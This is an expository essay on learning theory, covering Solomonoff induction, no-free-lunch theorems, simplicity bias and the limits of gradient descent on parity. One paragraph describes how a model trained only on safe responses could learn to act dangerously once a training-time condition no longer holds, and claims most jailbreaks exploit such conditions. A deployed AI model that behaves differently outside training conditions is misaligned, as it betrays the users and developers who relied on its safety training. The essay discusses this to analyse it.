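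Calculating the mixture exactly would require a list of all the programs that keep producing output, and because of the halting problem no algorithm can generate that list. Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's approach rigorous around 1970, included every program, even those that stall. One can then approximate ξ(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding to the total whenever one produces x. The total never falls, but there is no general way to tell how far it is from the true value.

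### Whether a weaker standard of computability helps

Sterkenburg considers whether approximating the mixture from below might be enough. One reason to think so is that Solomonoff's mixture is universal among the distributions that a program can approximate from below. This means that for each such distribution there is a fixed fraction such that the mixture gives every string at least that fraction of the probability the distribution gives it. The mixture also belongs to this class itself, so the diagonal argument does not apply to it at this level.

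But prediction requires the ratio ξ(x1)/ξ(x), which can go up or down as the approximations of both numbers rise. Using a construction from Putnam (1963), Sterkenburg proves that no procedure can approximate all these predictions from below. Given such a procedure, a program could write ones until the procedure shows that the predicted probability of another 1 exceeds one half. This has to happen, because an endless run of ones is computable and the mixture learns it. The program would then write a 0, return to writing ones until the procedure again shows a probability above one half, write another 0, and so on. The resulting sequence is computable, but every 0 comes when the mixture gives a 1 a probability above one half. The mixture therefore never learns the sequence, which contradicts the fact that it learns every computable sequence.

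Solomonoff's predictions are still computable in the limit: a program can produce estimates that eventually converge, though they may reverse many times first. But if we allow all predictors of this kind, Solomonoff's is not at least as good as every other one, because the diagonal argument also applies to this larger class. For every predictor that is computable in the limit, there is a sequence, also computable in the limit, that it never learns. The same is true at every further level of the standard hierarchy of ever weaker kinds of computability.

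To predict tomorrow's weather, a forecaster must stop approximating at some point today. If a program determines when to stop, the approximation and the stopping rule together form a computable predictor, and there is some computable sequence it cannot learn to predict. If no program can determine when to stop, Sterkenburg argues, it is misleading to call the predictions attainable.

### An ideal that nobody can reach

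Solomonoff's defenders accept that nobody can run his method. He suggested in 1997 that it could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for prediction systems, and Ebtekar and colleagues call it a formal optimum in the limit of infinite computing power. Designers can limit the number of programs and the steps each one may take, and the results approach the ideal as they raise those limits. Hutter used the mixture as the basis of AIXI, his model of an ideal reinforcement learning agent.

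Young argues that before studying practical solutions to a problem, it helps to know how one would solve it with unlimited computing power, and points to recent work that treats language models as approximations of Solomonoff induction. The original method is an awkward model of their training, however, because it predicts the continuation of a single sequence, whereas language models learn from a large collection of texts. Young's hierarchical version spreads its weight over many versions of Solomonoff's method and shifts it towards those that gave the training texts a high probability. The total excess loss again has a fixed limit, which depends on the complexity of the process that produced the texts, so the average excess per text shrinks towards zero as the collection grows.

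Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff induction gives much guidance as an ideal. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation of it for some choice of universal computer, because one can design a computer on which that predictor is the only program to run within the limits. We therefore learn very little about a language model by calling it an approximation of Solomonoff induction. Every computable approximation also lacks the ideal's main merit, which is that it learns every computable sequence. Different universal computers give different predictions, too, and an argument for preferring one of them looks much like an argument for a particular inductive bias. Sterkenburg thinks the only guidance left is to include as many hypotheses as possible, and he questions whether that advice required so much mathematics.

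His criticism is convincing for descriptions of existing systems, but the mathematics has a practical use. The regret bound holds for any weighted mixture, including a computable mixture of predictors that somebody has written down. With a thousand predictors of equal weight, the mixture's total loss never exceeds that of the best predictor by more than ten bits, however long the data. As Sterkenburg mentions, an active branch of machine learning starts from this idea. A designer can learn from Solomonoff how to combine predictors and how much adding another raises the regret bound, but still has to decide which ones to include.

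### Whether the defeating sequences are contrived

Carnap replied to Putnam that some patterns do not deserve attention. One of Putnam's examples was a sequence of objects in which those at prime-numbered positions are red. Sterkenburg reports Carnap's response that "no physicist would seriously consider" such a law. Carnap would admit only laws in which each item depends on a fixed number of items immediately before it. Putnam thought scientists could establish the prime-number law if it were true, so an adequate account of their methods must allow for it. Carnap's restriction would in any case allow 1, 0, 1, 0, in which each bit depends only on the one before.

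A theorem of Legg's further supports the objection. One short predictor learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, reaches the nth bit in fewer than 2^n steps. Given n bits of data, it runs every program of at most n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. It keeps the outputs that match the data and continue for at least one more bit, then returns the next bit from the first of these in a fixed order. The same method works with any other computable limit in place of 2^n, however fast it grows. The sequences that require long predictors are therefore, in Legg's words, "practically impossible to compute". If Hassabis had claimed only that one system can learn everything computable within a known time limit, a predictor of this kind would prove him right, at least with unlimited resources.

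But it would be far too slow to use. To predict the 101st bit, it would have to run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, which is more than 10^60 steps in all. Any predictor fast enough to use fails on some sequence that a computer can generate at nearly the same speed, because each new bit requires only running the predictor once and reversing its prediction. Legg notes that his bounds carry over to measures of complexity that include running time.

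How much this matters depends on where the data come from. In matching pennies, one player tries to guess whether the other will show heads or tails. An opponent with a copy of the guessing program can run it before each round and show the opposite side, as in the diagonal argument. The weather does not react to forecasts, so a forecaster has no reason to expect a sequence built to defeat the program. A source that does not react to predictions can still produce such a sequence by accident, just as any alternating sequence defeats the majority rule.

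## Why every learner needs assumptions

The diagonal argument shows that for each predictor, we can design a sequence on which it fails. The no-free-lunch theorems show that all learners, including one that guesses at random, have the same average score over all possible problems. LeCun cites these theorems to argue against general intelligence, while Hassabis accepts them but thinks they don't refute his claim.

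### What the theorems state

David Wolpert published the best-known version in 1996, for supervised learning, in which a learner sees some inputs with their correct labels and has to label the rest. Wolpert scored learners only on inputs outside the training data and averaged the scores over all functions from inputs to labels, weighting each function equally. Every learner gets the same average, which is 50% if there are two labels. Cullen Schaffer had proved a similar result in 1994. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) traces less formal versions back to Satosi Watanabe in 1969.

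In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready proved a counterpart for search, where an algorithm looks for the highest value of an unknown function f by trying one input after another, never the same one twice. For any two search algorithms a and b and any series of values v₁, …, v_m,

Σ_f P(v₁, …, v_m | f, a) = Σ_f P(v₁, …, v_m | f, b),

where the sums run over all functions. Averaged over all landscapes, an algorithm that climbs towards higher ground therefore finds the summit no sooner than one that heads downhill.

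Counting is enough to show the main idea of the supervised version. Suppose the inputs are the eight strings of three bits, and each has the label 0 or 1. In the training data, 000, 001, 010 and 011 have the label 0, and 100 has the label 1. The labels of 101, 110 and 111 are unknown, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 functions fit the data. A learner that assumes the label equals the first bit predicts 1 for all three, while a learner that assumes 100 is the only input with the label 1 predicts 0 for all three.

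| True labels of 101, 110, 111 | Correct answers from 1, 1, 1 | Correct answers from 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Any other answer also averages 1.5, because each hidden label is 0 in four of the eight rows and 1 in the other four. Using the training data more cleverly cannot help, since all eight functions produce the same training data. Ebtekar and colleagues give the general count. If there are n inputs and k possible labels, and the learner has seen the labels of m inputs, then k^(n−m) functions fit the data. For any unseen input, each of the k labels is correct under the same number of these functions.

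The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, proves a version of the no-free-lunch theorem that doesn't average over problems. It covers any learner that chooses between two labels after seeing m random examples, where m is less than half the number of possible inputs. For every such learner, there is a problem that some function solves perfectly, but on which the learner has an error rate of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The error rate is measured over all inputs, including those in the training data.

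To see where the constants come from, suppose that the examples are drawn from 2m equally likely inputs. At least half of these inputs stay unseen, and averaged over all functions, the learner mislabels half of the unseen inputs, so its average error is at least 1/4. Its expected error must therefore be at least 1/4 on at least one function. Let q be the probability that the error on that function reaches 1/8. The expected error is at most q + (1 − q)/8, and since it is at least 1/4, q must be at least 1/7.

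### From a tied average to "no general intelligence"

As an argument against general intelligence, the theorem needs two further steps:

1. Averaged over all possible problems, no learner does better than guessing.
2. A general intelligence would have to do better than guessing on this average.
3. Every successful learner is therefore a specialist, and no intelligence is general.

The statement about the average is a theorem, but it holds only if all problems have equal weight, only unseen inputs count, and all kinds of mistake are penalised equally. If overlooking a disease is penalised ten times as heavily as a false alarm, a program that always answers "ill" has a much better average than one that always answers "healthy", although neither has learned anything. These conditions hardly affect the argument, because a general intelligence would need more than a favourable scoring rule.

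The weak point is the requirement that a general intelligence beat the average over all functions. With a thousand inputs and yes-or-no labels, each function is a string of 1,000 bits, and there are 2^1000 such strings. Fewer than 2^981 descriptions are at most 980 bits long, so fewer than one string in 2^19 (about 524,000) can be shortened by 20 bits or more. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) gives the general bound that at most a fraction 2^(1−k) of strings can be shortened by k bits.

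Nearly every problem in the average is therefore as patternless as a record of coin tosses. Lattimore and Hutter regard learning such problems as no more interesting than predicting the tosses. They also note that if all problems had equal weight, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. A general intelligence does not have to beat this average, because failing to predict coin tosses does not make an intelligence narrow.

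The conclusion also depends on what "specialist" means. Suppose that 100 yes-or-no labels are hidden from a learner. Whatever it answers, it gets at least 75 of them right for only about one in 3.5 million of the functions that fit its data, but that is still more than 10^23 functions. A learner could be a specialist in this sense and still handle every problem that anyone will ever pose. Whether it does depends on which functions these are, and the theorem does not determine that.

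Wolpert never claimed that all learners are equally good in practice. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he writes a learner's performance as an inner product, a sum with one term for each possible target function:

expected error = Σ_f (error if f is the truth) × P(f | data).

The learner determines its error on each possible function, and the world determines how probable each function is. A learner does well if its errors are small for the probable functions. If all functions are equally probable before the data arrive, every learner has the same expected error on unseen inputs. Wolpert compares two scientists who have the same set of favourite learning algorithms. One picks the algorithm that does best on held-out data, and the other picks the worst. Each scientist's way of choosing is itself a learning algorithm, so there is no reason to prefer the first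 without an assumption about the world. Almost everyone does prefer the first scientist, and so makes such an assumption.

The theorems therefore support a weaker claim than LeCun's. Every learner needs assumptions, but those assumptions could in principle suit a very wide range of problems.

### A preference for simple functions

Lattimore and Hutter propose one assumption for all purposes, the preference for short programs that underlies Solomonoff induction. They cite earlier work showing that some unequal weightings still produce a tie, so unequal weights alone are not enough. With Solomonoff's weights, they prove that some learner has an average error below 50%.

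They call this result "extremely weak", and the proof shows why. The learner sees all but a fixed number of the labels. If every label it has seen is 1, it predicts 1 for the rest. Otherwise, it uses a method that is no worse than guessing. The whole gain comes from the function that is 1 everywhere, whose weight stays above a fixed value no matter how many inputs there are.

Their second result covers far more problems. The learner picks the simplest function that agrees with all the labels it has seen. If these labels are a small random part of a large and regular set of inputs, its error on the rest is, leaving aside some constants, at most about

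2 × (complexity of the true function in bits) / (number of labels seen).

With 100,000 labels and a function whose complexity is 500 bits, the bound is about 1%. The constants are estimated at a few hundred bits each. For a patternless function, the complexity is about as large as the number of inputs, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

The learner also needs well-chosen examples. In their illustration, the inputs are the sixteen strings of four bits and the label is the first bit. A learner that sees only the first eight strings, 0000 to 0111, sees nothing but zeros. The simplest function that fits is 0 everywhere, which is wrong for all eight remaining strings. If coin tosses determine which labels the learner sees, it will probably find the right rule. (With so few inputs, the choice of universal computer could still change which function counts as simplest.)

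Since the length of the shortest program is incomputable, Lattimore and Hutter suggest using ordinary compression software as a substitute. They also argue that preferring short programs doesn't favour one kind of structured problem over another, but the choice of universal computer can introduce such a bias.

### Whether data and networks share this preference

Goldblum and colleagues argue that the assumption fits the world and is already built into neural networks. To show that real labels have structure, they used trained networks to compress them. Labels take few bits to store when a network assigns them high probabilities, but the compressed file must also include the network and the decoding software. The 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, would take about 166,000 bits to write out directly. The compressed file was much smaller,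 even with the network and software included. The same was true of CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular datasets they tried. If every possible labelling were equally likely, savings this large would be almost impossible.

They then looked for the preference in the networks. Convolutional networks, which are built for images, assume that neighbouring pixels belong together. Goldblum and colleagues trained small ones on tables about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, with each column of the table turned into one pixel. Neighbouring pixels then had nothing in particular to do with each other, but the networks still predicted well on unseen rows. To explain this, the team used a bound in which R is the true error of a trained network h, R̂ is its error on n training examples, and P(h) is the weight given to h before training. With probability at least 1 − δ,

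R ≤ R̂ + √[(ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n].

If P gives more weight to networks that compress well, a simple solution has a small ln 1/P(h) and therefore a tight bound. In their tests, the bound came close to the networks' actual error. The networks' bias towards simple solutions could therefore account for most of their success, even though their built-in assumption about neighbouring pixels was useless.

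Two experiments tested language models for this preference. The first used number sequences from small formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15, and measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula code that produces it. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to more complex sequences, and its largest version, with 175 billion weights, favoured simple sequences more strongly than the smaller ones. GPT-3 could have learned this preference from the large amount of human text it was trained on, so the second experiment used untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights. These generated binary sequences of length ten, and sequences that repeat a short block, such as 0, 0, 0, ... or 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., appeared exponentially more often than the rest.

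The experiment with random weights matters more, because it shows a preference that exists before the network has seen any data. But that preference is for repetition, which is only a small part of what short programs can produce. A short program can also print the digits of π, which nobody would expect a random network to continue. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 theoretical result by Gon Buzaglo and co-authors that goes somewhat further. In a wide network, random weights are disproportionately likely to compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Ebtekar and colleagues add that nobody yet knows whether the preference extends to all short programs.

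Goldblum and colleagues also dispute the common lesson that an expert must pick a suitable learner for each problem. They calculate that if a program tests 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples and keeps the best, the probability is above 99% that its measured error is within 3.4 percentage points of its true error. The required number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. They also combined GoogLeNet, a small image network that does well on small datasets, with a larger transformer that does well on large ones, and added a penalty for relying on the transformer. The combination did well on both small and large datasets.

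The calculation guarantees that the winning model's score is accurate, but that model will still be poor if all 100 million models make the wrong assumptions. Shared structure between the problems people pose and the models they have built prevents this in practice, and the experiments are good evidence of such structure across pictures, tables and simple sequences.

### Assumptions as an input

Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald, in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), object that the theorems treat a learner as a fixed rule that turns data into predictions, with any assumptions built in. Many standard methods instead take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of candidate functions chosen by the user. One such method returns the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. By itself, this method doesn't favour straight lines, short programs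 or anything else.

Such a method can have a guarantee that holds for every model of limited size. With enough random examples, its error will probably be close to that of the best candidate in the model. The no-free-lunch theorems don't contradict this, because the best candidate may itself have a high error. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that learning theory can justify a general method even though it cannot justify any particular assumption. As with the architectures in the debate about Putnam's argument, something else has to supply a suitable model for each problem.

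### Success in the limit

Some learners seem to need no assumptions. A learner is universally consistent if, whatever probability distribution generates the data, its error approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of examples grows without limit. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give the example of the k-nearest-neighbour rule, which labels a new point by a majority vote among the k training points closest to it. The rule is universally consistent if k grows with the number of training points, but more slowly.

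This is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems because the problem and the amount of data are fixed in a different order. In the textbook theorem, the number of examples is fixed first, and there is always some problem for which it is too small, whereas in universal consistency the problem is fixed first and the number of examples can grow as large as necessary. For example, if the labels are arranged like black and white squares on a board, the nearest-neighbour rule does well once every square contains many examples. But for a million examples, there is always a board with squares so small that most of them are empty.

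For this reason, universal consistency does not guarantee how fast the error falls. Luc Devroye proved in 1982 that for any learner and any rate, however slow, there is a problem on which the error falls more slowly, even if the labels contain no noise. A user whose learner still has a high error after a million examples therefore cannot tell whether another million will help. Guaranteeing a rate requires excluding some problems, for instance by assuming that nearby points usually have the same label. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf likewise conclude that learning is possible only if one rules out the artificial cases in which the data contain no information about new points.

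### Where the first assumption comes from

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that defending a preference for simplicity by its past success requires the assumption it is supposed to support. In their example of an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18, about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and about 15 quintillion of them give each possible value at 0. Most people choose f(x) = x over the cubic function that also fits, and might defend this by saying that straight lines are a small family and so less likely to fit the data by luck. With remainders after division by 19, there are 361 lines of the form ax + b, compared with 130,321 polynomials with powers up to x³.

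But the cubic function also belongs to a family of 361, all the functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. The standard measures of a family's size are the same for this family and the lines, and so are the guarantees based on them, even though the lines look natural and this family looks tailored to the data. Whether the truth is a line or the cubic function, the family that contains it does well and the other does badly. A low power of x is not a reliable sign of simplicity either. The function that returns 0 when x is below 10 and 10 otherwise takes one short line of code, but low-degree polynomials fit it very poorly.

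A learner with experience of earlier problems still needs assumptions, because learning from those problems is itself a learning problem. Suppose a learner has faced a hundred problems, each a labelling of the same eight strings of three bits, and the label copied the first bit every time. The 101st problem could still have any of the 256 possible labellings, and for each one there is exactly one history that begins with those hundred problems and ends with that labelling. If all histories have equal weight, the first hundred problems don't help the learner predict the 101st.

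Evolution doesn't avoid the need for assumptions either. Selection can strengthen a preference that the first generation already had, but it can't create one. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18. Each day the creatures are given one number, and those that don't return it unchanged die. After days with 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors get these three right. But if every function was equally common in the first generation, only one survivor in nineteen lives through a fourth day with a new number, the same as by chance.

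Ebtekar and colleagues also draw a consequence for AI safety. Suppose developers train a system only on safe responses, and some condition holds throughout training but not afterwards. The training data fit "be safe" and "be safe while the condition holds, dangerous otherwise" equally well, so only the system's inductive bias determines which it learns. The researchers think most tricks for getting past a language model's safety training work by introducing such a condition.

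They challenge Goldblum and colleagues to say what "low complexity" is relative to and why anyone should expect it. They replace simplicity with accessibility: a function is accessible if a short program can produce it using any of the information the learner already has. For an AI system with a command line and an internet connection, a large program it can download with a one-line command is very accessible, but next year's sports results are not. They believe that nature also has such a bias, because molecules form some simple computing devices far more readily than others. Some functions were therefore more common than others in the first generation of living things.

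Formally, they give Solomonoff's mixture access to this background information. Let L(M) be the mixture's total logarithmic loss on the data x, and L(p) that of a rival predictor p. They prove that

L(M) − L(p) ≤ I(p : x) + c,

where c is a constant and I(p : x) is the number of bits by which the rival's code shortens the description of x, beyond what the background information already allows. A rival can therefore win by a wide margin only if its code contains a good deal of the answer. A second theorem shows that no short program can be expected to produce such a code from the background information, even with the help of random numbers. A predictor with next year's results written into it would beat the mixture, but nobody is in a position to write it.

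The theorem guarantees only that none of the methods it covers would do much better than the mixture, not that the mixture's predictions will be right. It is therefore consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems, since in a patternless world the mixture would do about as badly as other methods. The guarantee would be a good reason to prefer the mixture if anyone could run it, but no algorithm can, so the theorem is little help in choosing assumptions for a learner with limited time. Ebtekar and colleagues set aside the trade-off between computing time and data.

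The guarantee also depends on how predictions are scored. With logarithmic loss, a predictor can limit its loss by giving 0 and 1 each a probability near one half. If the score is the number of mistakes, the predictor must choose one bit each time, and the diagonal argument then gives a sequence on which the mixture gets every bit wrong. Either "always 0" or "always 1" gets at least half of that sequence right, and both are as accessible as a program can be. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but point out that no computable process is likely to generate such a sequence. They hope that a weaker bound holds for other scores.

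The missing justification matters more to some people than to others. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no experience can prove that the future will resemble the past. This problem affects every learner, including all of science, so it gives no special reason to doubt that a machine could be as general as people are. Someone who wants to know whether one network can learn both pictures and tables can rely on evidence like that of Goldblum and colleagues, with the same trust in past experience that they need for everything else.

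### Generality relative to a set of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) builds the need for assumptions into its definition of artificial general intelligence. It defines an agent as general only relative to a family of tasks, a probability for each task, a way of scoring and a budget of resources such as time and memory. The agent must also meet nine conditions, including succeeding on most tasks, benefiting from earlier tasks and coping with small changes.

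Most of the theorems follow almost directly from the definition. Majumdar proves that an agent can be general under one set of probabilities but not under another by putting all the probability first on a task the agent does well and then on one it does badly. The proof that no agent has a high average under every set of probabilities uses the same idea, since the lowest possible average is the score on the worst task. A bound on how well results from a sample of tasks reflect the whole family follows from a theorem that Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky published in 2017.

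Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can destroy generality, but the proof supports only a weaker claim. If the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks and the agent fails on 1%, no shift of less than four percentage points can stop the agent from counting as general. The claim that no program can certify general intelligence relies on Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no algorithm can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about their behaviour. But that theorem concerns programs that may run for ever. With a time limit and a finite list of tasks, an examiner could run the agent on each task and check the results.

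The paper therefore adds little mathematics to the earlier theorems, but its definition helps check claims about general intelligence. Hassabis's phrase "anything computable" identifies a family of tasks but does not specify how much weight each one gets, while LeCun's "small number of tasks" gives every task the same weight.

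## Which algorithms training can find

Training may never find the weights that carry out an algorithm, even if they exist. It starts from some initial weights and usually improves them by gradient descent. The loss measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones, and the gradient measures how fast the loss would change with a small change in each weight. At each step, training computes the gradient and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

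Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, explain that a network of moderate size can represent any function that a program computes efficiently, that is, in a polynomial number of steps, and that choosing among such networks takes a moderate number of examples. Finding the weights is the greater difficulty, since nobody knows an efficient way to find the best ones in every case. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, note that finding the best weights is NP-hard even for a network with two hidden units and data that such a network has labelled perfectly. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no efficient general solution.

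### Parity with a secret subset

The standard example is a version of parity that uses a secret subset of the bits. Each string's label shows whether the number of ones in that subset is odd or even, and the learner has to predict the labels of new random strings.

Ordinary algebra finds the subset quickly. Suppose there are three bits, and let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for the bits in the subset and 0 for the others. If 100 is labelled "odd", then s₁ = 1. If 110 is also labelled "odd", then s₁ + s₂ is odd, so s₂ = 0. If 011 is labelled "odd" too, then s₂ + s₃ is odd, so s₃ = 1, and the subset is the first and third bits. For d bits, a little more than d random examples are usually enough, and solving the equations takes about d³ steps.

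Gradient descent does far worse. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 10d units, more than enough to represent every parity of d bits. With the number of training steps fixed, accuracy fell as d grew. At around 30 bits, the networks did no better than guessing in any reasonable time.

To see why, let h(x) be the correct label of x, written as 1 for even and −1 for odd, and let p(x) be the network's output. With the squared loss ½(p(x) − h(x))², the gradient for one weight is

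average of p(x)g(x) − average of h(x)g(x),

where g(x) is how fast the output on x changes with that weight. The averages run over all strings. The first one is the same whichever subset is the secret one, so only the second carries any information about the target.

That second average measures how well g correlates with the target. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated with each other. As a result, the squared correlations of g with all 2^d parities add up to the average of g², by the same mathematics as Pythagoras' theorem. A weight can respond strongly to one parity and not at all to the others, or very weakly to all of them, but it cannot respond strongly to most. For a randomly chosen target, summing over all the weights gives

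variance of the gradient ≤ G² / 2^d,

where G² is the average squared size of the output's sensitivity to the weights. With 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically at most about G/33,000. With 100 bits it is at most about G/10¹⁵, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can easily lose in rounding. A program that estimates the gradient from a sample of strings also introduces random error, and to make this error smaller than the signal it would need roughly 2^d strings.

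A deeper or wider network does not help, because the argument holds for any differentiable network with any weights. Each training step is almost the same for every target, so training follows almost the same path and ends with weights that contain almost no information about the secret subset.

Abbe and Sandon turned this into a theorem by comparing training on the real labels with training on coin tosses. If each step averages over m examples and adds random noise of size σ to the weights, then

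accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (J/σ) × (1/m + C)^(1/4).

J is roughly how far the gradients would move the weights if the labels were coin tosses, and C is the average squared correlation between two randomly chosen targets, which is 2^(−n) for parities of n bits. A sharper version for parity shows that gradient descent cannot reach any useful accuracy for large n, even with 2^(n/10) steps (about 10³⁰ for 1,000 bits) and noise whose variance is only 2^(−n/10). The same small amount of noise in the labels would not stop the algebraic method, so the failure comes from gradient descent and not from the data.

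The size of the subset matters. If it contains only three of 100 bits, there are 161,700 candidates and gradient descent can find the right one. If it contains 50, there are about 10²⁹. Abbe and Sandon prove that gradient descent over the full data, under their conditions, learns parities of k bits efficiently only if k stays fixed as the strings get longer. (Winning moves in the game of Nim depend on parities too.)

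### A network built to imitate any learner

Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a single example or a small batch. With one example per step (m = 1), the bound above excludes nothing. Abbe and Sandon prove that in this case, given a suitable initial network, stochastic gradient descent can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parity, with almost the same accuracy.

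The proof sets up the network as a computer. Some parts perform calculations and are designed so that training can't alter them. Other weights serve as memory, and the circuits around them are arranged so that each gradient step writes the intended value. The gradient for a single example contains that example's details, whereas an average over many examples mixes their details together. The network receives no update when its prediction is already correct, so Abbe and Sandon add random bits to avoid losing those examples.

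The initial weights don't depend on the function to be learned, and they can even implement one master algorithm that learns everything learnable within a chosen limit on examples and time. This is the best theoretical support for Hassabis's claim that a general architecture can learn anything computable, at least for functions that are efficiently learnable. But the designers put the learning algorithm into the network before training starts. Like the laptop with a sorting program, the network succeeds because somebody supplied the program, which here is a learning algorithm. Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to use such a network. They conclude, more modestly, that proving a general limit on deep learning requires further assumptions about how the training works.

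The contrast between single examples and averages depends on numerical precision. Abbe and colleagues study training that rounds each gradient to multiples of a number ρ and uses batches of b examples. If b is below 1/(8ρ), some network trained this way can imitate any learner that uses examples. If b is well above (log n)/ρ², where n is the input length, training is no more powerful than a learner that can only obtain approximate averages over the data, and such a learner cannot find secret parities. With ρ = 1/1,024, the limits are 128 examples and about a million times log n, and the theorems don't settle what happens between them. Each doubling of the batch size requires only one more bit of precision to keep the first guarantee.

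These positive results all rely on a carefully designed initial network. In practice, engineers start from random weights, which treat all the bits alike. Abbe and Sandon use this symmetry to show that if training from every starting point fails for a random subset of the bits, then training from random weights also fails for a typical fixed subset. They also prove that stochastic gradient descent fails on parity if enough noise is added to the initial weights and to each step.

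### Functions that no efficient learner can predict

Parity is hard for one kind of training, but some functions are probably hard for every learner. The argument relies on one-way functions from cryptography, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers seems to be an example, since nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. If one-way functions exist, cryptographers can use them to build families of pseudorandom functions. A secret key selects one function, which anyone with the key can compute quickly. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish the function's outputs from coin tosses.

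Suppose an efficient learner could see some inputs and outputs of such a function and then predict new outputs better than chance. Training it on some outputs and checking its predictions on others would then distinguish the function from coin tosses. Nothing can predict real coin tosses better than chance, so good predictions would show that the outputs came from a pseudorandom function. By assumption no efficient test can do this, so no such learner exists. The argument goes back to Leslie Valiant's work in 1984, and it applies to every efficient method, including gradient descent on any network. Abbe and colleagues call the assumption mild because it amounts to the existence of cryptography, although nobody has proved it.

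This limit differs from the no-free-lunch theorems, which give most of their weight to patternless functions. A pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key has a short program, and a few hundred output bits would normally identify the key. A learner that prefers short programs would therefore succeed with unlimited time, but trying all 2^128 keys at a billion billion per second would take about ten trillion years. Hassabis's "enough time and memory" covers this case in principle, but no real machine could run that long.

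People design ciphers to hide their keys, and natural data may contain few functions like them. The theorem is a limit on learning *every* efficiently computable function from inputs and outputs alone. It doesn't exclude a learner that handles all the functions people care about, or one that also gets other information.

### Training on the intermediate steps

In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Malach (2023) considers training data that show each step of a calculation as well as the answer. A next-token predictor learns to predict each token from those before it, so every intermediate result is first a label and then an input for later steps. Malach proves that for any efficiently computable function, there is a dataset of this kind from which even a linear predictor can efficiently learn to compute the function with few errors. A linear predictor scores each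 possible next token with a weighted sum of its inputs and picks the token with the highest score.

By itself, a linear predictor cannot compute even the parity of two bits a and b. With one intermediate token c, it can:

1. Write c = 1 if a + b is at least 2, and c = 0 otherwise.
2. Answer 1 if a + b − 2c is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

For two ones, c is 1 and the sum in the last step is 0, so the answer is 0. Circuits made of such steps can carry out any efficient computation. Each step is easy to learn on its own, and the training text contains the correct result of every step.

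Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens the length complexity of a problem. A linear predictor can learn any parity of n bits with a number of tokens proportional to log n, whereas earlier work by Noam Wies and co-authors needed a number proportional to n. In another of Malach's constructions, combining more bits in each step reduces the number of tokens but makes each step harder to learn. If each step can combine k bits, about n/k steps are enough, but gradient-based learning of each step takes roughly (n/k)^k operations. For 100 bits, raising k from 2 to 10 reduces the number of steps from about 50 to 10 but increases the operations needed to learn each step from roughly 2,500 to ten billion.

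This is consistent with the cryptographic argument, because a full record of a cipher's steps reveals the information the key kept secret, just as partial parities of the secret subset reveal which bits are in it. The theorem guarantees that a suitable dataset exists, but someone who already has the algorithm has to produce it. Malach acknowledges that such data can be expensive or impossible to get. He concludes that if some program has general intelligence, training a simple predictor on suitable data could in theory reproduce it. That is correct, but the whole problem is then how to get the data.

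Malach's multiplication experiment used a network with 775 million weights and no attention. He took all pairs of four-digit numbers, trained the network on 75% of them with the steps of long multiplication written out, and tested it on 1,000 of the rest. It got 96.9% of the products exactly right, the same as a language model with 7 billion weights that another team had trained on arithmetic. GPT-4 got 5.3% without this special training. The comparison shows how much written steps help, but the test was fairly easy in one respect, because the network had seen most pairs of four-digit numbers and the test numbers were no longer than the training numbers.

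Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found a similar effect with images. Each input was a series of k small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and the label was the parity of the slopes. One system trained on the label alone for 20,000 steps. The other was also given the slope of each line and trained for 2,500 steps. The first system learned much more slowly, and with more images it made no visible progress.

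*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves such a result for a one-layer transformer. The transformer combines the secret bits in pairs, then combines those results in pairs, and so on until one parity remains. With 128 bits and a secret subset of 64, there are more than 10³⁷ possible subsets but only 8,128 pairs of bits, so gradient descent can find a pair far more easily than the whole subset. If training supplies the correct result of every pair, a single gradient update is enough. If the network has to continue from its own intermediate results, the number of updates it needs grows only with the logarithm of the subset's size, provided it can use extra data to check those results.

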